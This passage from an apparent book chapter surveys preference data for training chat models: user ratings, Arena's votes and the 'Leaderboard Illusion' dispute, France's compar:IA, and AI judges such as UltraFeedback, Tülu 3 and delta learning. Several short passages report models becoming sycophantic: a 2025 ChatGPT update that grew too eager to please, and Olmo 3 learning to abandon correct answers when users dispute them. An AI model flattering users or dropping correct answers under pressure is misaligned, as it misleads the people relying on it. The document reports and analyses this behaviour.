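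OpenAssistant is an older and at least partial exception to the stricter statement, since it released models, along with rankings and a full account of how it collected them. But its main RLHF model was a version of Meta's LLaMA, trained on rankings of human-written replies. Lambert's statement holds if it means a fully open model whose makers also published human comparisons of its own answers, but it is too strong if it covers any open-weight model tuned on public human data.

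## Can feedback from users and shared public collections fill the gap?

A company with a popular chatbot gets many free ratings of its model's answers from users. Developers without such a product can use public voting sites and shared conversation logs. These sources provide a few hundred thousand public votes and about two million real conversations. But few of the votes concern any one model, and many of the answers come with terms that forbid training on them.

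### What companies learn from their users

OpenAI sometimes shows ChatGPT users two answers and asks which is better. This gives it comparisons between answers from its own latest models, made by people who had a real reason to ask the question. But the choice can be nearly arbitrary when the answers are very similar, as in a pair Lambert shows in *Lecture 8* of his RLHF course.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons are simpler, but they rate one answer at a time, and the Bradley–Terry model needs comparisons between two answers. A developer can instead train a model to predict the rating and use the prediction as a reward, or use Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), a method related to DPO that trains on single answers marked good or bad.

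Even if few users press the feedback buttons, a popular app can collect many ratings. Suppose an app gives 10 million answers a day and users rate one in a thousand. The company gets 10,000 ratings a day, and in less than five months it has as many ratings as Meta had comparisons for Llama 2.

Companies can also use less direct signals. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) lists several, such as whether the user continues the conversation, the tone of their next message, and whether they come back the next day. The researchers chose to train on heart emojis that users add to answers. Hearts are rare, but a large product collects enough of them. They are also clearly positive and correlate with longer-term measures of satisfaction. A rephrased request is more ambiguous, because the first answer may have missed the point or the user may have changed their mind.

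Some companies use this feedback very quickly. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, says it collects billions of tokens from users' interactions with the current version of its Composer model, converts them into rewards, and produces a new version every five hours. Because the data comes from such a recent version of the model, it is almost entirely on-policy.

When people run a downloaded model on their own computers, their requests, ratings and complaints stay there, so the model's developer doesn't see them. If another company builds a product on the model, that company gets the feedback. *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent* explains, for example, that Cursor's Composer 2.5 started from the open weights of Kimi 2.5. Cursor can learn from every programmer who uses Composer, but Kimi's developer sees that feedback only if Cursor shares it.

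A developer that releases weights can also run a product, as Meta has done. The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), a non-profit that makes fully open models, has thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons on its research demos, but a demo needs many visitors to collect a useful number of ratings.

User feedback can also make a model worse. In April 2025, OpenAI updated ChatGPT using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as an additional reward, and the model became too eager to please. OpenAI thinks the ratings may have contributed, along with changes to memory and fresher data, although each change had looked beneficial by itself. If users, like paid labellers, favour answers that agree with them, a model trained on their ratings can learn to flatter them.

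### How Arena collects votes

Arena is the best-known attempt to collect user feedback in public. It began in 2023 as Chatbot Arena, a student project at the University of California, Berkeley. It later became LMArena, then took its present name in January 2026.

On Arena, a visitor types any request and two unnamed language models answer. The visitor picks the better answer, declares a tie or marks both as bad, and Arena then reveals the models' names. According to Arena's *FAQ*, votes cast after the names appear don't count towards the rankings. Arena ranks the models by giving each a single overall score, calculated with the Bradley–Terry model.

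Since May 2025, visitors have been able to continue a conversation after voting. The site picks two new models and gives both the winning answer as the previous turn. About 30% of the votes in a 2025 data release came from these later rounds, so the earlier answers often came from models other than the two being compared, which can affect the result. Google's Gemini models won less often in later rounds, but the drop was smaller when the preceding answer also came from a Gemini model.

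Arena had collected about 3 million votes by May 2025. *$100M in eight months*, a post by Arena's chief executive, Angelopoulos, reports more than 82 million votes, 700 million conversations and 10 million monthly visitors by June 2026. The company began selling evaluations to businesses in September 2025 and announced a $150 million funding round in January 2026. Its annualised revenue was then above $30 million and had more than tripled by June. The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses, just became a 100 million dollar business* (2026) notes that this income depends on how much customers use the service, so it may not recur.

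### What Arena has made public

| Release | What it contains | Can it train a reward model? |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena conversations, July 2023 | 33,000 conversations with votes, from April to June 2023 | Yes |
| LMSYS-Chat-1M | 1 million conversations, without votes | Not directly |
| Arena-human-preference-100k | 100,000 conversations with votes | Yes |
| Arena-human-preference-140k, July 2025 | 140,000 conversations with votes, from April to July 2025 | Yes |
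| Leaderboard history, 2026 | Every published score | No |

LMSYS (2023), the research group that started the site, published the first set, which includes both models' names, the full conversations and the users' votes. The latest large text release, from LMArena (2025), has similar information and covers more than 100 languages, with slightly more than half the data in English. For training a general reward model, these are some of the largest public collections of people's judgments of responses to their own requests.

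Together, the three sets with votes contain about 273,000 conversations, or roughly one for every 300 votes Arena had collected by June 2026, although Arena's total also includes votes on images, video and code.

Arena's promises about data have become weaker. In May 2025, LMArena (2025) said that from 1 July it would publish every vote behind its public leaderboard. It isn't clear whether it did. In its April 2026 policy, Arena (2026) commits only to releasing "a fraction" of its data. Even the 2025 promise covered only the votes and the names of the models, with a portion of the conversations released at Arena's discretion. Outsiders could use the votes and names to check the rankings, but training a reward model also requires the text of the answers.

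Arena now has a commercial reason to hold data back. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that Arena's paying customers get samples of the feedback behind their results. Publishing all the feedback would give away part of what those customers pay for.

### *The Leaderboard Illusion*

Companies whose models appear on Arena can get data that the public can't. When Arena sends a visitor's request to a company's own servers, the company can keep the request. The developer of an open-weight model may not see these requests, because another company often hosts the model. Under the policy in force in early 2025, the developer could use the public releases or ask for 20% of the data involving its model.

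Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) estimated the resulting imbalance in *The Leaderboard Illusion*. They combined records of 2 million battles, Arena's term for its paired contests, and examined 243 models from 42 developers between January 2024 and April 2025. By their estimates, OpenAI received 20.4% of the data and Google 19.2%. Divided by type of model, 61.4% of the data went to closed models, 29.7% to 83 open-weight models, and 8.9% to 41 fully open models.

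These shares are based on how many battles each developer's models took part in, so they indicate how much data a developer could have collected, not how much it kept or trained on.

The difference per model is smaller than the difference in totals. If the other 119 models were all closed, each received about 0.52% of the data on average, compared with 0.36% for an open-weight model and 0.22% for a fully open one. OpenAI and Google received so much more data partly because they entered many models and Arena showed some of them very often. On some days, a single model from either company took part in 34% of all battles. The highest daily share for a model from Reka, a small startup, was 3.3%.

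Private testing added to the imbalance. Arena let developers test several unnamed versions of a model before releasing one, and Meta had 27 on the site shortly before it released Llama 4. Each version brings in more prompts. When Cohere, where many of the researchers worked, entered three versions, its share of prompts rose from 5.9% to 19.4%. Arena had also stopped showing 88% of open-weight models and 89% of fully open ones, compared with 80% of closed models.

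The researchers then tested whether training on Arena data helped. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model three times with the same settings, changing only the share of training examples that came from Arena. GPT-4o compared each version's answers with those of Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on ArenaHard, a set of 500 difficult prompts taken from the site. The researchers also tested each version on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge.

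| Training examples from Arena | Win rate on ArenaHard (%) | MMLU score (%) |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0% | 23.5 | 66.5 |
| 30% | 42.7 | 64.4 |
| 70% | 49.9 | 65.9 |

The win rate more than doubled, and the first 30% of Arena data produced most of the gain. Training on Arena conversations clearly improves a model's answers to Arena-style prompts, at least as judged by GPT-4o. The experiment doesn't show that the model improved in general. Its MMLU scores fell slightly, but a multiple-choice test is a poor measure of how well a model writes or explains, so the effect on other everyday requests is unknown.

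It also doesn't measure the value of the votes. The researchers used instruction tuning, without a reward model or DPO, so the gain came from Arena's conversations. A developer with only the prompts might get much of the same benefit by having a strong model answer them.

Part of the advantage may come from repeated prompts. Of the requests Cohere received in December 2024, 7.3% appeared again word for word in January 2025. A developer with one month's prompts has therefore already seen some of the next month's test. The researchers take this as a sign that developers could tune their models to Arena at the expense of other uses.

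### Arena's reply

LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* disputed much of this. It objected that ArenaHard is a fixed test scored by a language model, so the experiment couldn't show what would happen on the live site, where people vote. This criticism is fair. Singh and colleagues cite a 98.6% correlation between ArenaHard and Arena's human rankings, but that correlation comes from comparing many different models and might not hold for one trained on Arena's own prompts.

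LMArena also objected to a figure of 8.8% for open models and gave the official share as 40.9%. The two sides mostly agree on the numbers, since the paper's 8.9% covers only fully open models and adding open-weight models brings the total to 38.6%.

Singh and colleagues and LMArena disagree more about private testing. If a company tests many versions and publishes only the best score, some of that score will be luck. Singh and colleagues entered two identical copies of a model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the difference was within the margin of error and that any boost disappears as new votes come in. It estimated the effect at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. Even if the boost fades, the developer keeps the extra data from the tests.

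LMArena said that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that larger companies enter more models because they build more. It agreed to mark some scores as provisional and to list the models it retires. Its April 2026 policy still allows several private versions. Under the policy, public models normally have an equal chance of appearing, with a higher chance for new and leading models, and Arena shares conversations with companies testing unreleased models to help them improve.

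In *How to Fix the Chatbot Arena?*, Dominguez-Olmedo (2025) proposed releasing all of the data, which would give every developer the same access. Arena's organisers had argued that access is good because it helps developers build what millions of people prefer. If they are right, that is also a reason to give more developers the data. However, full release would make it even easier to tune a model to the leaderboard and would expose more of what users typed.

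### Looking for feedback in conversation logs

Public logs contain far more conversations than the datasets that include votes. LMSYS-Chat-1M has a million conversations with 25 models, collected from 210,000 IP addresses through Arena and a demo of the chatbot Vicuna. WildChat-1M is about the same size. Its contributors agreed to share their conversations in return for free access to ChatGPT.

Neither log records which of two answers a user preferred, so researchers have to infer what users thought from what they did next. *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) tested ways to do this on people's conversations with a deployed chatbot. One treated an answer as poor if the person left straight after it. The researchers call such signals "coarse proxy" measures because a long reply from the user, for instance, could be a tirade against the chatbot. Their software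 also struggled to judge the mood of very short messages.

The same user behaviour can mean different things in different products. Leaving a conversation may be a bad sign for a chatbot that people talk to for fun, but someone who asks how long to boil an egg will leave once they have the answer.

Explicit complaints are clearer. If a user writes "No, I meant the river, not the bank", the previous answer was probably wrong. To make a comparison, a researcher could pair that answer with the model's next attempt. But the model had more information the second time, so the pair may teach a reward model to prefer answers that happen to match a later clarification.

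The people who contribute to these collections are also a particular group. Arena's visitors include many developers, and some visitors test models with puzzles, such as counting the letter "r" in "strawberry". Singh and colleagues note that the 33,000 conversations in the first release include dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none that mention Chaucer. The mix has since broadened, at least in language. The share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025.

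Consent also makes public collections differ from private product data. People who know that strangers may read their conversations will tend to leave out medical problems, company documents and anything embarrassing. A public log can therefore miss some of the requests for which people most need a good answer, even when its operators are honest about its purpose.

### A public collection in France

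*The future of open human feedback* (Don-Yehiya, Burtenshaw, Fernandez Astudillo et al., 2025) calls for an open system for collecting feedback on AI. In *compar:IA* (2026), Termignon, Zilinskas and colleagues describe the proposal as drawing on peer production, open-source software and citizen science, which all let many people contribute to something anyone can use. They see their own project, a voting site run by the French government, as part of the same effort.

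compar:IA opened in October 2024 and works much like Arena, on whose code its developers based the first version. Visitors need no account, but they must tick a box agreeing that others may reuse their data. They can vote on a whole conversation or react to single messages. By 7 February 2026, the site had collected more than 600,000 prompts and 250,000 votes, 89% of the data in French. It has about six times as many votes as HelpSteer3-Preference has pairs, though several paid annotators judged each of those pairs.

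The French Ministry of Culture and the state's digital directorate pay for the project, the clearest example so far of public funding for preference data. The ministry has begun extending it to Lithuania, Sweden and Denmark, aiming for tens of thousands of prompts and votes in each new language. It also hopes to create a shared European service, but the countries haven't settled how they would run it. Arena started a funding programme for academics in February 2026, but it supports research on evaluation and doesn't commit Arena to releasing more votes.

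compar:IA uses a language model to screen conversations for personal information before publishing them. It leaves out any conversation the model flags, along with its votes, which removes about 5% of the total. The team considered hiding only the sensitive words but decided the risk of missing some was too high. To protect privacy, the site also doesn't ask users about their age, education or occupation, so nobody can tell whose preferences the votes represent or correct for groups that rarely take part.

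### Could a shared collection work on a larger scale?

Cost is probably not the main problem. The 600,000 prompts on compar:IA needed about 1.2 million answers. If each answer cost one cent to generate, they would cost $12,000 in total, or about 5 cents per vote. Staff and software would add to the cost, but a vote would probably still cost much less than a comparison from an annotation firm.

Giving people a reason to take part is harder. OpenAssistant relied on volunteers' enthusiasm, while Arena and compar:IA offer free access to many models. compar:IA also gets visitors through schools, and Termignon and colleagues expected more than 1.5 million students to use it in 2026 through a national digital-skills course. This could produce many votes, but it would tilt the data further towards schoolwork. Science and education already account for 32% of prompts, while law and health account for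 about 3% each.

Companies with successful products have less reason to share their users' feedback. That feedback gives them an advantage over competitors, and they can download a public collection whether or not they contribute to it.

Closed models create a legal problem as well. They attract visitors, but compar:IA's terms allow people to use their answers only for analysis and evaluation, and the same restriction covers some open-weight models. In February 2026, 29 of the site's 104 models were closed. If it paired models evenly, only about 52% of votes would involve two answers from models that weren't closed:

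$$\frac{75}{104} \times \frac{74}{103} \approx 0.52.$$

The share that a developer could safely train on would be even lower because some open-weight models are restricted. A site with only unrestricted models would avoid this problem but might have fewer visitors.

Any site that lets strangers vote also risks manipulation. Arena uses bot detection, daily limits on votes from each IP address, and a delay before updating the leaderboard, which gives its staff time to deal with problems. Hiding the models' names makes it harder to favour one company, but someone who wanted to influence future models could still vote for every answer that recommended a certain product or took a certain political side. Usually only one person judges each pair of answers, so there is no second vote to check the first against. Requiring accounts would help, but compar:IA avoids them because they put people off.

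One advantage of a permanent site over a one-time dataset is that it can keep adding new models, but older votes still lose value. compar:IA at first ran open-weight models without the background instructions that closed models usually have, so its early votes may underrate the open-weight models. The votes are also spread across 104 models. With even pairing, each model would have appeared in about 4,800 of the 250,000 votes, fewer than Meta collected in the first and smallest batch for Llama 2. A developer who wanted on-policy data for one model would need the site to show that model much more often.

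There is little evidence yet on how well models trained on these votes perform. In October 2025, the compar:IA team surveyed people who had asked for its data. Of the 25 who replied, eight said they had used it to train models, but Termignon and colleagues report no results from such a model. A direct test would be to train one open model on compar:IA's votes and another on the same number of purchased French comparisons, then ask French speakers which model they prefer.

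The prompts are easier to reuse than the votes. A developer can have its own model answer them, so the new answers don't carry another company's restrictions. A person or another model then has to judge which answers are better.

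## Can AI judgments replace human ones?

A language model can judge answers to everyday requests well enough to train a good open model, probably at about a hundredth of the cost of paying people. Several of the best-known open models were trained on preference data produced this way. But researchers who combined human and AI judgments got better reward models than they did from AI judgments alone. AI judges also tend to favour long answers, and many of them belong to companies that restrict what customers may do with the output.

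### How to make AI feedback

The usual method has five steps:

1. Collect prompts, often from public logs and instruction datasets.
2. Have several different models answer each prompt.
3. Ask a strong model, the judge, to score the answers.
4. Pair a high-scoring answer with a lower-scoring one.
5. Train on the pairs, either with DPO or by building a reward model.

*UltraFeedback* (Cui, Yuan and colleagues, 2023) used AI judgments in place of human ones on a large scale. It took 63,967 prompts from six public collections and had four models, chosen at random from a pool of 17, answer each one. The pool ranged from small open models to GPT-4. It included several sizes of the same model family, which kept a family's writing style from appearing only in good answers or only in bad ones.

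GPT-4 then scored each of the 255,864 answers from 1 to 5 on instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Each request included all four answers to a prompt and a description of what each score meant, and required a reason for every score. The scores produced 340,025 comparisons, more than three times as many as in OpenAI's public summarisation set.

To see how well these labels matched human ones, the researchers trained a 13-billion-parameter reward model and tested it on four sets of human comparisons. When trained only on GPT-4's labels, it picked the human choice 66.8% of the time on average. Adding three public datasets, two of human comparisons and one of Reddit votes, raised the average to 71.0%. Almost all of the gain came from the three tests drawn from those same datasets. On the fourth, which neither version had trained on, the model scored 65.1% without the added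 data and 65.2% with it.

Tunstall, Beeching and colleagues (2023) used UltraFeedback to train *Zephyr*, a 7-billion-parameter chatbot from Hugging Face. The company had more success with these free labels than with the comparisons it bought. The team first tuned the open-weight model Mistral 7B on about 200,000 conversations written by GPT-3.5 Turbo. They then paired the best answer to each UltraFeedback prompt with one of the other three, chosen at random, and trained the model on these pairs with DPO. A training run took two to four hours on 16 GPUs.

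Zephyr scored 7.34 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a test of conversation, against 6.86 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model, for which Meta had bought more than a million comparisons. Llama 2 scored slightly higher on AlpacaEval, another chat test, with 92.7% to Zephyr's 90.6%. This was an impressive result for a small team, but it doesn't show that GPT-4's labels were better than Meta's. Zephyr's base model, Mistral 7B, was newer and unusually strong for its size. GPT-4 also graded both tests, so Zephyr was graded by the same model whose preferences it had been trained on.

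### Tülu 3

*Tülu 3*, by Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) at Ai2, updated the method and tested its parts separately. The team trained Meta's Llama 3.1 base models with instruction tuning, then DPO, and finally reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where a program checks whether an answer is correct.

For on-policy comparisons, the team had its own instruction-tuned model write one answer in each pair and a different model write the other. GPT-4o scored the answers on the same four qualities as in UltraFeedback. With the same prompts, including these pairs gave better results than using only other models' answers. However, the team lists only 19,444 of the 271,409 pairs in the 8-billion-parameter model's final training data as on-policy.

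An AI judge is particularly useful for labeling a new model's answers, because a team can use it as soon as the model has written them, without waiting for an annotation firm.

The choice of judge made little difference. The team had five models label the same 10,000 UltraFeedback prompts and trained a model on each set of labels. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels averaged 57.3 across the team's tests, and the one trained on labels from Meta's open-weight Llama 3.1 405B averaged 57.2. Labels from the weakest of the five judges, Llama 3.1 70B, produced a model that averaged 56.6.

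The prompts mattered more. Results improved as new prompts were added, but making more preference pairs from the same 64,000 UltraFeedback prompts did not help overall. Ivison and colleagues had earlier found UltraFeedback generally better than other public preference datasets, but Tülu 3's mixture beat UltraFeedback by 1.8 points on the 8-billion-parameter model and 3.3 on the 70-billion one.

The team also took the prompts from UltraFeedback and two human-labelled datasets, HelpSteer2 and MultiPref, generated new answers with newer models, and had GPT-4o label them. The new versions trained better models than the originals. Because the answers had changed as well as the labels, this result doesn't show that AI judgments are better than human ones.

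The finished models did slightly better on average than Meta's Llama 3.1 Instruct models, which started from the same base models. The last row of the table is calculated from the published scores.

| Tülu 3 / Llama 3.1 Instruct | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Average of all tests | 65.1 / 62.9 | 76.2 / 74.1 | 80.7 / 79.0 |
| AlpacaEval 2 | 34.5 / 24.2 | 49.8 / 33.4 | 51.4 / 38.5 |
| Safety | 85.5 / 75.2 | 88.3 / 76.5 | 86.7 / 86.8 |
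| Average without those two | 66.1 / 65.6 | 77.7 / 78.0 | 83.6 / 83.1 |

Most of Tülu's lead comes from safety at the two smaller sizes and from AlpacaEval 2, where a language model scores the answers. On the remaining tests, which cover knowledge, reasoning, maths, code and following instructions, Tülu and Meta's models are about equal. That is still a considerable achievement for an open recipe, but it can't be credited to AI feedback alone, because Tülu's other training stages also differed from Meta's.

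When a program can check a model's answers, its checks are a better guide for training than an AI judge's opinions. At the largest model size, DPO on GPT-4o's preferences lowered the score on MATH, a set of competition maths problems, from 63.4 to 59.9. Training with verifiable rewards then raised it to 67.3.

### Learning from two weak answers

Tülu 3 relied on answers and judgments from models much stronger than its smallest one. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) found that such strong models are often unnecessary. Training on pairs of weak answers can improve a stronger model if one answer in each pair is reliably better than the other. The "delta" is this gap in quality.

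In one experiment, researchers removed every UltraFeedback answer written by a model about as good as Llama 3.2 3B or better. They then trained the stronger Llama 3.1 8B Instruct on the remaining answers in two ways.

| Training | MATH | Average of eight tests |
|---|---:|---:|
| None | 43.0 | 63.9 |
| Instruction tuning on the preferred weak answers | 34.6 | 56.1 |
| DPO on the weak and weaker pairs | 43.9 | 64.5 |

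Instruction tuning on the preferred answers made the model imitate answers that were worse than its own, and its maths score fell by 8.4 points. DPO used the same preferred answers but taught the model how they differed from the rejected ones, and the score rose by 0.9 points.

The effect is easier to see in a simpler experiment with a Llama model that normally wrote about six bold headings per answer. After researchers trained it to prefer answers with three headings to answers with two, it wrote 81. When they reversed the labels, it wrote about one, and when both answers had three headings, it hardly changed. The model had learned to write more headings, but not how many were enough. The same thing could happen with any quality that is good only in moderation.

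Geng and colleagues also prove that the method can work in a much simpler setting, where models sort points into two groups. Each model is a direction in space, and its skill $\alpha$ is the cosine of the angle between that direction and the perfect one. Its accuracy is $1 - \arccos(\alpha)/\pi$. Training moves the student towards the better teacher's direction and away from the worse teacher's. The student's skill starts to rise if

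$$(\alpha_c - \alpha_r)(1 - \alpha_0^2) - \alpha_0 n > 0,$$

where $\alpha_c$ and $\alpha_r$ are the skills of the better and worse teachers, $\alpha_0$ is the student's, and $n$ measures how far the difference between the teachers points towards the student's existing errors.

Suppose the teachers have skills of 0.5 and 0.3, which makes them 67% and 60% accurate, while the student has a skill of 0.8 and is 80% accurate. The first term is $0.2 \times 0.36 = 0.072$, so the student improves as long as $n$ is below 0.09. With very many dimensions, unrelated errors are almost at right angles, so $n$ is usually close to zero. Real language models learn from much of the same text, so their errors may be less independent.

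The researchers then used the idea to replace Tülu 3's preference data. For each prompt, they took an answer from Qwen 2.5 3B as preferred and one from the 1.5-billion-parameter version as rejected, without using a judge. The 8-billion-parameter Tülu model averaged 57.2 before preference training, 63.0 with the original data and 63.4 with the new pairs. When GPT-4o judged the same pairs, it chose the larger model's answer 80.5% of the time.

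A gap in quality between paired answers doesn't always help. Pairing answers from a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model with those from the 32- or 14-billion versions made the Tülu model worse. The researchers suspect that both answers were so much better than Tülu's own that DPO taught it to avoid good behaviour.

### Olmo 3 and Dolci

Ai2 adopted delta learning for its next fully open models. *Olmo 3* (2025) reports that answers that had stopped being useful as examples to imitate became useful again when paired with even worse answers.

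Dolci is the collection of data that Ai2 used for instruction tuning and the later stages of Olmo 3's training. Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, describe the preference data for the 7-billion-parameter Instruct model, which has three parts:

- 125,000 delta pairs, with preferred answers from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B.
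- 125,000 pairs that GPT-4.1 selected from the answers of 23 open models.
- 10,000 pairs based on longer, artificially generated conversations.

People did not judge the answers in any of these parts, but they wrote many of the prompts, some of which came from WildChat's public logs. Because the data is public, other researchers can reuse the recipe. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), for example, used it with 2.1 million instruction examples and 150,000 preference pairs.

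Delta learning replaces judgments of individual answers with the assumption that the larger model's answer is better. This is reasonable for maths or knowledge, but some faults also grow with model size. Larger models are often more likely to abandon a correct answer when a user disputes it, and Blank and colleagues found that Olmo 3 learned this behaviour from its preference data.

### Using people where they help most

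A project can combine human and AI judges by using a few human labels to guide a much larger number of AI ones. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources, many of which language models had already labelled.

They began with a small set of pairs that people had carefully checked. They trained a reward model, found the checked pairs it got wrong or got right with low confidence, and searched the larger pool for similar ones. They looked for eight similar pairs for each pair the model got wrong, four for each it got right with 60% confidence, and only one for each it got right with 90% confidence. Language models then labelled the new pairs, using similar human-labelled examples as a reference.

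After eight rounds, the researchers had about a million pairs. They used the resulting reward models and more AI labelling to filter the rest automatically, and ended up with 26 million pairs. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on these pairs averaged 85.8% across seven benchmarks, while the best earlier open reward model, with 70 billion parameters, averaged 73.8%.

The researchers also compared human and AI filtering in the first round. Filtering by language models alone improved the reward model by only 0.1 points, which could be chance. Giving the AI judges human-labelled examples added another 0.9 points. Human filtering improved the starting reward model by 2.3 points.

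Those people had a lot of help. In a separate test, annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers improved the reward model by 0.4 points. The gain rose to 1.1 points with AI-written notes on what the user wanted and how to judge the answers, and to 3.2 points with search engines and AI assistants as well. Most of the benefit of human labelling came from careful checking, which many purchased or volunteered judgments don't include.

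Another way to save human effort is to send people only the comparisons where human judgment makes a difference. Miranda, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Hybrid Preferences* with a system called HyPER. They used MultiPref, whose pairs have both human and AI labels, so they could try any mixture of the two without collecting more data. They trained a model to predict how good a reward model each mixture would produce, then chose the mixture predicted to produce the best one.

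Miranda and colleagues found that the chosen mixtures of human and AI labels gave better reward models than either kind alone, and that the method also worked in simulations on three other datasets. Human labels were especially useful for prompts that raised moderate safety concerns or were moderately complex. A project could use this to decide where to spend a small annotation budget, although training the predictor requires a dataset with both kinds of label.

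Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) reduce the number of judgments instead. Their system, *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collects answers from 30 open-weight models and predicts a score for each answer, with a range showing how uncertain the prediction is. One of their methods then picks the two answers whose scores could differ most, measured from the top of one range to the bottom of the other.

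Suppose the score ranges are 0.8 to 1.2 for answer A, −0.5 to 1.5 for B, and −0.1 to 0.1 for C. A has the highest predicted score and C the lowest, but their scores can differ by at most 1.3. A and B could differ by as much as 1.7, so the system sends those two to the judge. The system retrains the reward model on each new batch of judgments and uses the updated model to choose the next pairs.

This method matched or beat the usual ways of choosing pairs with as little as one-sixth of the labelled data. It also needs only one comparison per prompt, whereas UltraFeedback's method scores four answers. However, the labels came from a language model, and AI labels are already cheap. The saving would matter much more with human labels, but these are noisier, and the researchers did not test whether it would be as large.

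### Costs and direct tests

Geng and colleagues put the cost of GPT-4o's labels for Tülu 3 at about $10,000, or less than four cents for each of roughly 271,000 pairs. Each label required GPT-4o to score four answers. At the illustrative human price of $3.75 per comparison used earlier, the same number of pairs would cost about $1 million. Either way, the project must also pay for the computing to generate the answers.

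In a small test by Cui and colleagues, GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. Three students judged 400 pairs of answers, choosing a winner or a tie. Any two students agreed 55% to 58% of the time, while GPT-4 agreed with each student 59% to 61% of the time. It matched the majority verdict of the three 68.6% of the time.

The researchers also compared GPT-4's verdicts on their own models with the students' verdicts. The average win rates over three chat tests were similar, at 67.3% from GPT-4 and 64.3% from the students. But the students' figure was 11 points higher than GPT-4's on one test and 15 points lower on another.

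None of these experiments fully answers whether human or AI labels train the better assistant. Skywork's comes closest, but it measured reward models and covered only one round of filtering. A direct test would train the same model twice on the same prompts and answers, once with human labels and once with AI labels, and then ask new people which version they prefer. MultiPref already includes both sets of labels.

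### What AI judges get wrong

A judge can't reliably recognise a correct answer to a problem it doesn't understand. Cui and colleagues had an expert work out the right answers to the reasoning questions in their test. The results were close to the students' verdicts and showed that GPT-4 had scored their model too low. Today's models are much better at such problems, so this limit matters much less than it did in 2023. But even a better judge lacks information about which of two reasonable answers a particular user would prefer.

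A model trained on an AI judge's labels can surpass the judge. In the delta learning experiments, a model improved by learning from answers worse than its own. Skywork's best reward models also scored higher than GPT-4o on all seven benchmarks. Individual labels can be wrong, but on average they have to favor the better answer.

AI judges, like human ones, favor long answers. Geng and colleagues used the same pairs of answers to train two models, one on GPT-4o's labels and the other on the assumption that the larger model's answer was better. The first model wrote answers about 200 characters longer. Its average score was similar, but it did worse on AlpacaEval 2, which corrects for length.

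The Tülu team used a version of DPO that reduces this problem. Ordinary DPO compares $\beta\,h(y)$ for the two answers, where $h(y)$ is the log-ratio defined earlier. This log-ratio is a sum over tokens, so a long answer has more chances to build up a high total. The modified version divides by the number of tokens and compares $\beta\,h(y)/|y|$. If a 400-token answer has a total of 4 and a 100-token answer has a total of 2, the long answer is ahead under ordinary DPO, but the short answer is ahead under the modified version, with 0.02 per token against 0.01. In the team's trials on UltraFeedback, the best run with the modified version averaged 57.3, compared with 55.2 for ordinary DPO and 55.7 for the model before preference training.

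Judges can also favour certain styles, including their own. This was a particular risk in UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 scored some of its own answers. A model trained on such labels may learn to sound like the judge without becoming more useful, and it would still score higher on a test marked by the same judge. Using several judges from different developers should help, provided they don't all favour the same styles.

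It is harder to say whose values an AI judge's ratings reflect. A project can publish the scoring instructions it writes, so they are easier to inspect than the opinions of anonymous labellers. But when the instructions say to reward helpfulness, the model's interpretation of "helpful" depends on training that its developer has mostly kept private. If models' judgments reflect the same values as their writing, AI feedback will spread the narrow set of values that Zhang and colleagues found in language models' answers.

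Labeling each pair once with a single AI judge also hides disagreement among people, who were divided over many of MultiPref's pairs. Running the same judge several times measures the judge's consistency, not how much people disagree.

### Depending on other companies' models

A project that uses a closed model as a judge depends on an AI company instead of an annotation firm. The company can change its prices, and if it withdraws the model, nobody can repeat the labelling exactly. The Tülu team had to replace some of the models in UltraFeedback's pool because they were no longer available.

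The company's terms can be a bigger obstacle. Reuters noted in November 2026 that distillation is not itself illegal, but OpenAI's and Anthropic's terms restrict customers' use of it to build competing models. A university's research model may not compete with ChatGPT in practice, but a company that later builds a product on that model might.

Distillation became an international dispute in September 2026, when three American security agencies accused Chinese developers of extracting capabilities from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok on an "industrial scale" since at least late 2024. *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (Chan, 2026) reports that the agencies said the developers had broken the American companies' terms of use by sending requests through several routes to gain unauthorised access, and that teams had shared premium subscriptions bought in bulk. *US intelligence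 advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (Stan, 2026) lists the accused as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

China's foreign ministry called the accusations unfounded and credited the country's progress to its own technology. According to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), the commerce ministry argued that distillation is a neutral method that developers everywhere use, including American ones, and warned of countermeasures if the United States acts against Chinese companies. Both governments could be partly right, since a customer can break a contract by using a common technique on a service that forbids it.

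Training on a closed model's judgments is different from copying its answers. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, while the average answer in UltraFeedback is about 305 tokens long and can contain facts, reasoning and a recognisable style, all of which a student model can imitate. Hundreds of thousands of judgments can still transfer a lot, but they are a much less direct way to reproduce another model's abilities.

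Open projects have often done both:

| Preference recipe | Closed models that wrote text | Closed models that judged |
|---|---|---|
| Zephyr | GPT-3.5 Turbo wrote the instruction-tuning conversations; GPT-4 and others wrote some compared answers | GPT-4 |
| Tülu 3 | GPT-4o rewrote some prompts; closed models wrote some answers | GPT-4o |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | None in the two main sets of pairs | GPT-4.1, for about half the pairs |
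| Geng and colleagues' Qwen pairs | None | None |

The distinction may not protect a project legally, because a score is also output from the model. An open-weight judge with a suitable licence is safer, and the Tülu comparison suggests that using one would reduce quality only slightly.

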